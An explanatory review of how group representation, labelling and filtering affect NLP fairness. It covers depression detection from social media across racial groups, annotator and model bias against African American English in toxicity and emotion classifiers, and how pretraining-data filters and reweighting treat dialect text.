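The benefit of adding texts depends on the exponent $p$. Halving the first term of the formula takes four times as many records from the group if $p$ is 0.5, but 32 times as many if $p$ is 0.2. *Representation Matters* estimated $p$ to be near 0.5 for one set of photographs and near 0.2 for skin images of older patients.

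Training a separate model for each group can make predictions worse for both groups, because each model has less data. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that separate classifiers raised the error rates of both groups. *Representation Matters* found that adding group membership to a shared model's inputs could increase the losses of very small groups. One compromise gives B its own slopes but pulls them towards the pooled slopes when B has few texts, much as MRP does for sparse cells. All of these methods need group labels, which the law may restrict.

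In the pronoun example, a group-specific term would remove group B's excess error but wouldn't make its predictions useful. B's correct slope is 0, so the model would give everyone in the group the same score, whether or not they were depressed. Helping B would require features related to depression in that group. The same problem can arise between languages. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between first-person pronouns and the severity of depression in Korean speech, perhaps because Korean speakers often leave pronouns out.

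Chen and colleagues suggest looking for new features where the gap is widest. In the income data, the model missed 41% of high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs but only 16% of the men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of the men. More detailed categories of managerial work might therefore narrow the gap.

If the missing information isn't in the texts, the developer has to collect a different kind of data, such as private conversations instead of public posts. People may be more open in private, but they have more to lose if the data leak. *Representation Matters* warns that collecting more data from a particular group can subject its members to extra surveillance or bypass their consent.

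## Depression detection: what happened when group sizes were equalised

The pronoun example used made-up slopes, but researchers have found a similar pattern in real data. Since the early 2010s, they have trained models to predict depression from people's social media posts. Two of these studies equalised the sizes of demographic groups.

### Two Twitter datasets

In *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021) studied two datasets built by other researchers. CLPsych covers 950 Twitter users and Multitask covers 2,800. Half the users in each had tweeted that they were diagnosed with depression, and the other half were users of similar age and gender who had not. The healthy half could therefore include people who had a diagnosis but had not tweeted about it.

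Neither dataset recorded race, so Aguirre and colleagues used software to infer it from the words in users' tweets, with 82% accuracy in its developers' tests. They inferred gender with a similar tool, which had 83% accuracy. The main analysis included only users for whom the tools gave more than 95% confidence. There were so few Black, Hispanic and Asian users that the researchers combined them into one group, people of colour. The CLPsych training data contained no Hispanic men.

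Which groups appeared under-represented depended on the tool used to label users. By the word-based labels, women and White users were over-represented in the datasets. For 622 CLPsych users, Aguirre and colleagues could also guess gender and race from names, and by those labels men and Black users were over-represented instead. Hispanic users were scarce by either method.

The classifier was a logistic regression. Its inputs included word frequencies, topics and the categories of LIWC, a dictionary that groups words under headings such as pronouns and anger. Aguirre and colleagues trained it 100 times, each time on a random sample of users drawn with replacement (bootstrapping), and averaged the results.

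In CLPsych, F1 was 0.77 for White women, 0.74 for White men and 0.76 for men of colour, but only 0.41 for women of colour. In Multitask, men of colour had the lowest score, 0.45, and women of colour had the highest, 0.91. The two datasets were built in nearly the same way, so it is hard to see why a model would perform poorly for women of colour in one and men of colour in the other. Small sample sizes probably explain part of the difference.

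F1 also depends on how common depression is in a group. A model that finds 80% of cases and wrongly flags 20% of people without depression has an F1 of 0.80 if half the group has depression, but 0.62 if a fifth does. The datasets' creators matched healthy users to depressed ones by age and gender but not race, so the share with depression may differ between racial groups.

### Equal groups and smaller datasets

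Aguirre and colleagues then tested whether a shortage of data explained the gaps. They trained classifiers on equal, gradually increasing numbers of users from each group. Even at equal sizes, errors were still more common for people of colour than for White users. After using all the users in a small group, the researchers kept adding users from the larger groups, and results for the small group kept improving. Some of what the classifiers learned from White users was therefore useful for people of colour, unlike in the pronoun example, where extra texts from group A made predictions for group B worse.

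In another test, they removed users from Multitask to change the group shares. One version had equal numbers in all four groups. Two others matched the groups' estimated shares of US Twitter users with depression, calculated by combining Twitter's demographics with depression rates from a national survey. One used a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) survey, which found similar rates across racial groups, and the other used NESARC, which found a rate about 1.25 times as high among White people.

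| | All users | CDC shares | NESARC shares | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| F1, women of colour | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| F1, White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| F1, men of colour | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The gap in the last row is an average over all pairs of groups. Equalising group sizes reduced it by a third, but mostly by lowering scores. F1 fell by 15 points for White women and White men and by 9 points for women of colour. It rose by only 3 points for men of colour, and the margins of error for their scores before and after the change overlap.

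Men of colour did better with the population shares than with equal groups, gaining 9 to 11 points, and the other groups lost less. The difference between the best and worst F1 was also slightly smaller, at 31 or 32 points instead of 34. The population shares were therefore better by F1, but equal groups were better by the equal opportunity gap. It is unclear what that gap measures here, because Aguirre and colleagues describe it as comparing false positive rates, while the usual definition compares true positive rates.

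Changing the group shares also changed the size of the dataset. If men of colour were the scarcest group, they limited the size of every balanced version. They make up 12% to 14% of the estimated population, so a dataset with population shares could be seven or eight times as large as their group, while one with equal groups could be only four times as large. This may explain why men of colour got a lower score with equal groups than with population shares, even though equal groups gave them a larger share of the training data. A model trained on a random subset of the same size would show how much of the drop in score came from deleting data alone, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

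Changing the input did not solve the problem either. When Aguirre and colleagues trained CLPsych classifiers on one type of input at a time, F1 for women of colour stayed between 0.41 and 0.47. Models trained on LIWC categories had some of the smallest gaps between groups but were the least accurate overall.

### What the users wrote about

In *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics*, Aguirre and Dredze (2021) looked for differences in subject matter that might explain the errors. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and had it link some topics to depression and others to demographic groups.

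Some of the results made clinical sense. A topic about mental health was more common among depressed users in three of the four Multitask groups, and a topic about sport was more common among healthy users in all four. But topics about the boy bands One Direction and 5 Seconds of Summer were also linked to depression. Other topics concerned fans voting in awards held while the researchers were collecting tweets. A model that associates a band with depression may do well on its own dataset but fail on tweets from another year.

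Among men of colour, these band topics were strongly linked to depression, while the mental health topic was not. Aguirre and Dredze took this as a sign that the dataset had too few depressed men of colour to be representative. For each topic, they calculated the share of its use in each group that came from users the classifier got wrong. For One Direction, the share was 95% among men of colour, compared with 16% among White men, 9% among White women and 2% among women of colour. Depressed users also accounted for 99.7% of the topic's use among men of colour. Percentages this extreme could easily come from one or two prolific fans in a very small group.

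A topic made up of African American English words was also associated with errors in CLPsych. Misclassified users accounted for 58% of the topic's use among women of colour, but only 10% among men of colour. Aguirre and Dredze suggest that the model was trained on too few examples of the dialect and gave its words too much weight. However, the model did badly on women of colour in general, so the dialect may not be the cause.

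African American English and Arabic topics also turned up among users whom the software had labelled as White women. Some of these labels were probably wrong, so the groups that Aguirre and colleagues had equalised may not have been quite the ones they intended.

### Black and White Facebook users in equal numbers

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* by asking people for their race. Participants in the United States also shared their Facebook posts and completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms of depression, scored from 0 to 27. The researchers could therefore predict how severe a person's symptoms were even if that person had never mentioned a diagnosis.

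After excluding people who had written fewer than 300 words, Rai and colleagues had 2,121 participants, of whom 438 were Black. They used coarsened exact matching on gender and five age bands to select 868, half Black and half White. This kept nearly all the Black participants and removed about 1,250 White ones. The groups had written similar amounts, with a median of about 12,600 words for Black participants and 14,300 for White participants.

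They then trained one model on each group and tested both models on both groups. This is the design described earlier for telling a shortage of data from a difference in language. The models were ridge regressions, which are linear models with a penalty on large coefficients. One version used words, short phrases, LIWC categories and 2,000 topics. The other used BERT embeddings. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores.

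| Model | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| Word features, trained on White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Word features, trained on Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT, trained on White users | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT, trained on Black users | 0.161 | 0.058 |

A correlation of 0.392 means that the predictions account for about 15% of the variation in White users' scores. For Black users, the figure is under 2% whichever group supplied the training data. With 434 people in each group, the true correlation plausibly lies between about 0.31 and 0.47 for the estimate of 0.392, and between about 0.03 and 0.22 for the estimate of 0.126. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Rai recalled in Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people’s Facebook posts* that the team re-ran the experiment many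 times because they suspected a mistake.

Even the result for White users is modest. *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning*, a meta-analysis, reports an average correlation of 0.63, although results varied widely across the studies it combines.

Rai and colleagues did not train a model on both groups together, so the table doesn't show how a single balanced model would perform. But a mixed dataset with the same 434 Black users would contain no more information about Black users than the dataset used to train the Black-only model. Adding White users could improve predictions for Black users only through patterns the two groups share, and the model trained on White users alone scored just 0.132 for Black users.

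### Pronouns and topics

To find the kinds of words whose link to depression differed by race, Rai and colleagues used interaction terms, as described earlier, but swapped the two sides of the equation. They used a person's PHQ-9 score, race, and the product of the two to predict how often that person used each kind of word, controlling for age and gender.

Across the whole sample, people with higher depression scores used "I", "me" and "my" more often. But this held only for White participants; Black participants' use of these words was unrelated to their scores. Black participants used the words more often overall, and their use varied about as much as White participants' did, so a lack of variation does not explain the missing link. A model that treats "I" as a sign of depression would therefore tend to overestimate Black users' scores, and would also fail to tell which of them were depressed.

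Aguirre and colleagues had seen hints of this on Twitter. They found no clear difference in pronoun use between depressed and healthy people of colour in CLPsych, or between depressed and healthy men of colour in Multitask. But they counted "I" and "we" together. In Rai and colleagues' sample, "I" became more common as depression scores rose while "we" became less common, so a combined count could hide a real difference.

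Of the 23 negative-emotion topics related to depression in the whole sample, five were related to it only among White participants: not belonging, self-criticism, worthlessness, anxiety about being an outsider, and despair. For the other 18, the study detected no difference between racial groups, which doesn't prove that there was none.

Rai and colleagues write that they over-represented Black participants to make differences easier to detect. But they did this by removing White participants, which makes differences harder to detect. For measures scaled to a variance of 1, the standard error of the difference between the groups' slopes was about 0.068 after matching, and would have been about 0.054 with everyone included. Matching did make the two groups similar in age and gender.

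### What could explain the difference

The groups were equally large and had written similar amounts, so a shortage of training data from Black users does not explain the result. Age and gender are also unlikely to explain it. Rai and colleagues also claim that matching ruled out other variables, but they did not match on income, education or region.

Random error in the questionnaire is an implausible sole explanation for why depression scores correlated less strongly with language among Black participants (0.126) than among White participants (0.392). The correlation would be weaker if the questionnaire measured depression less accurately in Black people, but for random error alone to cause a drop this large, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people would have to be about a tenth as large among Black participants as among White ones. Rai and colleagues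 also cite two studies in which the questionnaire, the PHQ-9, worked in the same way across racial groups.

To explain the result, Rai and colleagues suggested that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they did not measure, such as other kinds of words, tone of voice or speed of speech. In a letter to the journal, De Freitas objected that the result may reflect Facebook more than Black people's language. Posts are public, many people consider it taboo to disclose a mental illness, and for Black Americans depression can be tied to experiences of racism. They may therefore discuss it in private conversations, text messages or therapy instead.

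Rai's co-author Guntuku similarly said in an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the team did not know the exact reason. Guntuku suggested that the groups might differ in how they use social media, how much they disclose there or which words they use for depression online.

The study cannot rule out this explanation, because all its texts came from Facebook. Reticence would easily explain why a topic such as worthlessness is uninformative. Its effect on pronouns is less obvious, since people who never mention depression still write about themselves. But people who post less about their private lives when they are depressed might also use "I" less, which could cancel the usual increase.

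Two later studies suggest that the link between pronoun use and depression does depend on the setting, although neither compares racial groups. *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that students with depression used "I" more often than others when recalling a bad memory, but reports no such difference for good memories. *Fabla* compared spoken and typed diaries. Pronoun use correlated with depression in the spoken diaries (0.31) but not significantly in the typed ones. However, the study had only 73 people and made 36 comparisons, and none of the correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

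The models may also have been too weak. In another letter, Wang pointed out that Rai and colleagues had used BERT only to produce embeddings, when further training on the task usually works better. De Freitas noted that BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, while newer models were trained on far more everyday writing and perhaps more by Black authors. Because the same methods worked much better for White users, a weakness in the models would explain the gap only if it were specific to how Black users write. For example, one of Aguirre and Dredze's African American English topics includes "ima", meaning "I'm going to", which a pronoun count based on a word list might miss.

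Wang also asked why the model trained on Black users did better on White users (0.204) than on Black users (0.126), since models normally do best on the kind of data they learned from. The difference is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it could be chance, but it could also be real. Suppose a model uses a single word, whose frequency has a correlation of 0.3 with depression among White users and 0.1 among Black users. If the model learns to treat the word as a sign of depression, its predictions will have a correlation of 0.3 on White users and 0.1 on Black users, whichever group it was trained on. The table is therefore consistent with Black users' posts containing a weaker version of the same signal.

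The result gives less support to the idea that Black users express depression in different but equally clear words. If they did, a model trained on their posts should have learned some of those words and done noticeably better on Black users than the model trained on White users did. However, each model learned from only about 350 people at a time, so it could have missed expressions that few people use. De Freitas added that Black Americans differ widely in education, income, family structure and cultural identity. If they also differ in how they express depression, a small sample might not reveal the patterns.

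### Interviews and newer models

In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) tested different models in a different setting, using transcripts of 189 interviews designed to help diagnose psychological distress. They took Mental-RoBERTa, a language model trained on writing about mental health, and trained it further on the interviews, much as Wang had recommended. Their other model, GPT-4o-mini, received one, three or five labelled interviews as examples and judged the rest.

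The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of depressed people the model identifies and the share of other people it classifies as not depressed. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| | African American | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-RoBERTa | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Mental-RoBERTa, worst-group loss | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Mental-RoBERTa, penalty for unequal losses | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
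| GPT-4o-mini, one example | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini, three examples | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o-mini, five examples | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

With GPT-4o-mini, balanced accuracy was highest for African American participants in every version of the test. If this holds up, it contradicts the idea that depression doesn't show in Black people's language, and it fits De Freitas's argument that private settings and newer models would reveal more. But only nine of the African American participants had depression. If the model had missed one more of them, the group's balanced accuracy would have fallen by almost 6 points, and three more misses would have nearly erased its lead over White participants. The statistical tests that Junias and colleagues report don't measure this uncertainty, because they compare repeated runs on the same people. The study also classified people as depressed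 or not, rather than by severity, so its scores can't be compared directly with Rai and colleagues' correlations.

In some versions of the test, Junias and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to look for signs of depression such as frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". Given Rai and colleagues' findings, this might have made the model less accurate for African American participants. With one example, balanced accuracy for this group stayed at 0.84. With five examples, it fell from 0.81 to 0.74, but it also fell for the other two groups.

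The researchers equalised numbers only by gender. They cut each combination of gender and depression to 19 people, the number of depressed men, which left 76 of the 186 people whose gender they knew. They then trained Mental-RoBERTa with a loss that counts only the group on which the model is doing worst. The model identified 73% of depressed men, up from 39%, and 82% of depressed women, up from 53%. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.67 to 0.70 for men and stayed at 0.73 for women. Much of the increase in detected cases probably came from making depression more common in the training data, which leads a model to flag more people in every group. The results also don't clearly separate the effect of equal numbers from that of the new loss.

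Junias and colleagues changed only the loss function for race, because only three Hispanic participants had depression and equalising group sizes would have left too little data. The worst-group loss helped Hispanic participants a great deal but lowered the score for White participants by 10 points. A different loss, which penalised unequal results, almost eliminated the differences between groups in the share of cases found, but it did this by flagging nearly everyone. The model found at least 98% of depressed people in each group, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance, and only 12% of the Hispanic participants it flagged had depression.

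Newer models may also associate depression with the same symptoms regardless of culture. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) tested whether language models reproduce known cultural differences in the symptoms that people with depression report. When prompted in English to answer as people from different cultures, the models mostly kept to one ranking of symptoms. Prompts in local languages helped only partly. The study did not test how well models detect depression in people's writing, but a model that ranks symptoms the same way for every culture could easily miss depression that is expressed differently.

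*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested detection by asking GPT-4o and Qwen3 to rate the severity of depression in social media posts with matching meanings in English and Chinese. GPT-4o was right 44.6% of the time in English and 43.3% in Chinese. However, the models were less likely to give high severity ratings in Chinese, especially to the more severe cases. Because the posts were matched, differences in content are unlikely to be the cause. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would hardly notice the shift.

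## When labels and filters treat one dialect differently

In Rai and colleagues' depression study, the labels came from participants' answers to a questionnaire. Classifiers that detect toxic comments or emotions usually learn from the judgements of annotators, who may misread a dialect they don't speak. Language models learn from web pages, and automatic filters usually discard many pages before training starts. Mislabelling and uneven filtering both arise before the developer rebalances the data, and changing group counts doesn't correct them.

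### Twenty wrong labels

Suppose group B's 100 texts are all harmless, but annotators labelled 20 of them toxic. If the developer triples the weight of B's texts, or includes each one three times, the mislabelled texts count as 60 out of 300, which is still 20%.

The wrong labels do gain influence over the model. If all of group A's labels are right, B's wrong labels make up 2% of the raw data, 6% of a representative dataset and 10% of a balanced one.

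The damage can be worse than these figures show, because people who misread a dialect tend to misread particular words, whereas random labelling errors are spread evenly. Suppose 25 of B's texts contain a certain word, and all 20 mistakes are among them. Group A uses the word in 50 texts, which the annotators correctly labelled harmless. In the raw data, 20 of the 75 texts with the word (27%) are labelled toxic, so a classifier that relied on this word alone would not flag them. With weights of 3 for B and 0.78 for A, the toxic labels count as 60 out of about 114, or 53%, so the classifier flags every text that contains the word, whichever group wrote it.

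Testing may not reveal the problem. If the same annotators labelled the test set, a model that repeats their mistakes appears perfect on group B, while a model that does not flag the harmless texts appears to have missed 20 toxic ones.

### Toxicity labels

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, which found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in, so the labels depended on more than the tweets themselves.

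*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap and others, 2021) later linked the misreading to annotators' beliefs. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in the dialect as toxic. The annotators' race made no difference to these ratings.

Developers who use language models as annotators face the same problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All 19 rated texts in African American English as more likely to express anger than texts in standard American English, though the difference was statistically significant for only nine. Eighteen of the 19 also rated the African American English texts as more toxic.

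### False anger in emotion models

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, studied how emotion classifiers handle African American English. They began with 5.8 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014, and kept 2.7 million after removing very short tweets and those with links. They measured each tweet's dialect density, its average score on a list of features such as habitual "be", "ain't" and a missing "is" or "are" ("she a nurse"). Density tended to be higher in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (correlation 0.68).

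Twelve annotators then rated seven emotions in a sample of 875 tweets, about half of them with high dialect density. Three annotators were African American and fluent in the dialect, and the other nine did not speak it. For the high-density tweets, only the three speakers' ratings counted as the right answers.

Dorn and colleagues tested seven systems, but three performed too poorly to be informative. The other four were SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier based on BERT; a version of RoBERTa; GPT-4o-mini; and Latimer, a GPT model further trained on material such as community oral histories. Among tweets without anger, SpanEmo wrongly found it in 25% of low-density tweets and 60% of high-density ones. The other three made this mistake less often, in 11% to 15% of cases on average, but their rates were also 2.3 to 2.8 times as high for high-density tweets. GPT-4o-mini also missed joy four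 times as often in high-density tweets.

SpanEmo's rates are high partly because Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present whenever its score reached 0.05. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more real anger. Some of the difference in error rates between the two halves of the sample could also come from the labels instead of the models, because one or two dialect speakers labelled each high-density tweet, while an average of 3.4 people from both groups labelled each of the others.

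To find out which words mattered, the researchers predicted each person's and each model's ratings from the dialect features. The n-word, which can be friendly among Black speakers, had an average coefficient of 0.17 for the dialect speakers, 0.29 for the other annotators and 0.20 for the models. Yet the dialect speakers reported more of every emotion, including anger, except that the other annotators saw more disgust in high-density tweets. The two groups seem to have differed over which tweets were angry, so a developer could not correct the labels by lowering every anger score by the same amount.

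Across the county, the models' predictions of anger rose with a neighbourhood's share of African American residents, with a median correlation of 0.27. Nobody labelled most of those tweets by hand, so the correlation doesn't prove that the predictions were wrong. But given the errors in the labelled sample, a map of anger across a city based on such a model could partly reflect differences in dialect.

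### African American English in pretraining data

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched for African American English in 12 public collections of text, or corpora, used to pretrain language models. They counted every document for which a classifier built from tweets gave African American English the highest probability among several varieties of English. These documents made up 0.007% of the RedPajama corpus, 0.07% of C4 and 0.18% of RedPajama-v2. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, the share was 0.0009%.

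The true shares may be even lower. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked 1,054 of the texts from C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the classifier rated at 50% to 60% probability, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. After adjusting for the number of documents at each probability level, only about 42% of the texts rated above 50% contained the dialect. However, the classifier may have missed documents that use the dialect only in places.

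Much of the dialect text also seemed inauthentic. The speakers thought 51% of the C4 texts that did contain dialect features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be by a human at all, and others were posts in which companies imitated the dialect. About 12% of the documents the classifier had identified shared a run of eight tokens (words or parts of words) with hip hop lyrics. The speakers considered 29% of the dialect texts inappropriate for a language model to generate, and thought 25% reinforced stereotypes. Training data like this may be one reason language models imitate the dialect badly, as described earlier.

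### How filters treat the dialect

C4's creators discarded every page that contained a word from a block list of mostly sexual terms. Document counts from Deas and colleagues imply that this removed about 37% of the documents identified as African American English, but only 8% of all documents. A missing "is" or "are" was the most common dialect feature before filtering but was much less prominent afterwards. The speakers found fewer inappropriate and stereotyped texts among those that passed the block list, so it had some of its intended effect.

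Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters, which score texts for language, toxicity or quality. They took 235,490 texts from RedPajama-v2 that the classifier confidently identified as African American English and the same number that it identified as the English of White Americans. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American English texts lower average scores, so those texts are more likely to be discarded.

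This result depends on the unreliable classifier. The classifier gave every text at least an 80% probability of being in the dialect, but in C4 the speakers had found the dialect in less than a third of such texts. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, some of the texts the filters marked down may have been lists of search terms, which a developer would want to remove.

A second test avoided this problem by using texts from known sources. Eleven of the filters scored transcripts of conversations in the dialect higher than tweets or hip hop lyrics, so slang and profanity may lower a text's score more than grammar does. But few such transcripts are available online for these filters to keep.

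### Weighting what is left

When a filter removes a group's dialect texts more often than its other texts, giving equal extra weight to all the texts that remain does not restore the dialect's share. Suppose group B wrote 200 texts, and half of them contain some dialect feature. A filter keeps 20 of the 100 texts with the feature and 80 of the 100 without it, so the feature's share of B's texts falls from 50% to 20%. If a developer then triples the weight of the 100 remaining texts, they count as 60 with the feature and 240 without, and the share is still 20%.

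In general, let $D_B(x)$ be the original distribution of B's texts and $r(x)$ the probability that text $x$ passes the filter. The texts that pass have the distribution

$$\frac{D_B(x)\,r(x)}{\bar r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of $r(x)$ over B's texts. A weight for the whole group cannot change this distribution. Undoing the filter would require a weight of $1/r(x)$ for each text, which is 5 for texts with the feature and 1.25 for the others. Those weights would restore the 50% share, although the effective sample size would be only 64. But the developer would need to know how often each kind of text had passed, which is hard to find out after the other texts have gone.

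A block list sets $r(x)$ to zero for any text that contains a listed word, and weighting can't restore the removed texts. Synthetic data doesn't solve this either, because a generator reproduces the flaws of the texts it learns from, and its earlier training data may have passed through similar filters.

If the discarded pages still exist, the developer can change the filter and run it on them again. The developer could set a separate threshold for each dialect so that the filter removes the same share of both, but this needs a better dialect classifier than the one used on C4. Deas and colleagues recommend choosing sources and filters that retain representative dialect text, and involving people who speak the dialect. They examined only the data, so their study doesn't show how much a different filter would improve a trained model.

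Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, suggest publishing how often each filter flags text about different groups. They audited four filters on sentences that mention people's gender or region. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, C4's block list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 48% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two students who reviewed a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so that figure is probably higher than in a typical sample.

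### Correcting the labels

Wrong labels are easier to repair than missing texts, because people can reread the texts and correct the labels. In the example, suppose speakers of the dialect correct 15 of B's 20 wrong labels. After the developer triples the weights, the remaining five count as 15, fewer than the original 20. Among texts with the misread word, the weighted share labelled toxic falls from 53% to 13%.

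In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried to correct labels automatically. They used GPT-3 to reword tweets from African American English into the English of White Americans. If a toxicity classifier then labeled the reworded tweet harmless, they changed the original's label from toxic to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

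They compared this with two methods that leave the labels alone. One discourages the model from relying on dialect during training, and the other trains it only on the hardest-to-classify third of the tweets. They measured false positives on tweets in the dialect and how often each model flagged tweets by people who had stated their race.

| | False positives, dialect tweets | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, White authors | Gap |
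|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 points |
| Training against dialect cues | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 points |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 points |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 points |

Correcting the labels narrowed the gap between Black and White authors by about a third, while the other two methods barely changed it. F1 fell slightly, from 92.3 to 91.6, but the same annotators labeled the training and test data, so a lower score might mean the model repeated fewer of their mistakes. Changing 954 labels at random from toxic to harmless might also have reduced the false positives, so the researchers' check of 50 changes is the better evidence that the method chose the right tweets.

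Zhou and colleagues warned against using the method in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English. The method also never changes a label from harmless to toxic, so it can't correct the labels on abuse that annotators overlooked.

Another approach is to remove information about dialect from the classifier's internal representation. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect hate speech while making it hard for a second model to recognise the dialect from that representation. They report substantially fewer false positives on dialect texts, but Zhou and colleagues describe the improvement in fairness as small.

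Speakers of the dialect can also do the relabelling. Few experiments measure how much this improves a classifier, but *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea. The researchers collected toxicity labels for 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Half the labels came from members of the group discussed in the post and half from other people, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. They then trained the same model on different sets of labels and scored it against the group members' labels.

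| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Group members | 75.2% |
| Other people | 72.3% |
| Majority vote of both | 74.9% |

Training on group members' labels scored 2.9 points higher than training on other people's labels, but only 0.3 points higher than training on the majority vote. The test set had 669 posts, so 0.3 points is about two posts. The posts are artificial and mention the groups but aren't written in their dialects, so relabelling dialect texts might have a larger or smaller effect.

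A cheaper option is to keep the same annotators but tell them which dialect they are reading, as Sap and colleagues did. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that this can encourage annotators' biases instead of suppressing them. Showing annotators the surrounding conversation also has mixed effects. In Suvarna and colleagues' data, it reduced disagreement between group members and others for posts about Black and Asian people but increased it for the other six groups. A language model wrote those conversations, and real ones might be more informative.

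Correcting one dataset's labels may still leave a classifier worse at the dialect, because it usually starts from a pretrained language model. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found that recent models, including GPT-5.5, still show the weaker reasoning in African American English described earlier. Yang suspected the tokeniser, which splits text into pieces for the model, because it tends to split dialect text into more pieces. But when nine models received the text one character at a time, the accuracy gap widened for five and narrowed for four, so the problem lies at least partly in what the models learned during training.

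### When speakers disagree

Relabelling assumes that dialect speakers would mostly give the same answer, but how much they agree depends on the question. Dorn and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their three dialect speakers scored 0.71 on whether a tweet was angry. Deas and colleagues' three speakers scored 0.62 on whether a native speaker had probably written a text, but −0.02 on whether it reinforced a stereotype. The finding that 25% of texts reinforced a stereotype could therefore change a great deal with different judges.

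Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that members of the targeted groups also use among themselves. Twenty-one people from Black, LGBTQ+ and women's communities judged 100 posts for each of three slurs. For the n-word, agreement on whether and how the writer was reclaiming the word was 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance. Agreement on whether a moderation system should report the post was 0.17 if the writer belonged to the group and −0.06 if the writer did not. The sample was very small and came from networks of AI researchers, so it is weak evidence of how common each view is, but it shows that even people with similar professional backgrounds can agree at close to chance levels.

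The judgements also depended on who had written the post, which the text alone often doesn't reveal. Chance and colleagues compared the share of people who would report each post with its score from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. For posts with the n-word, the two differed by an average of 0.14 when the judges assumed the author was not Black, but by 0.42 when they assumed the author was. The detector in effect scores every post as if its author were not Black. Relabelling cannot fully correct this, because the same words may deserve different labels depending on who writes them.

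A majority vote can hide disagreement without resolving it. Suppose 40% of speakers would call a post toxic. A panel of three random speakers will label it toxic 35% of the time, and two such panels will give it different labels 46% of the time. A developer can avoid this by keeping every speaker's answer and training the model to predict the share who object. Somebody then has to decide how large that share must be before a post is removed.
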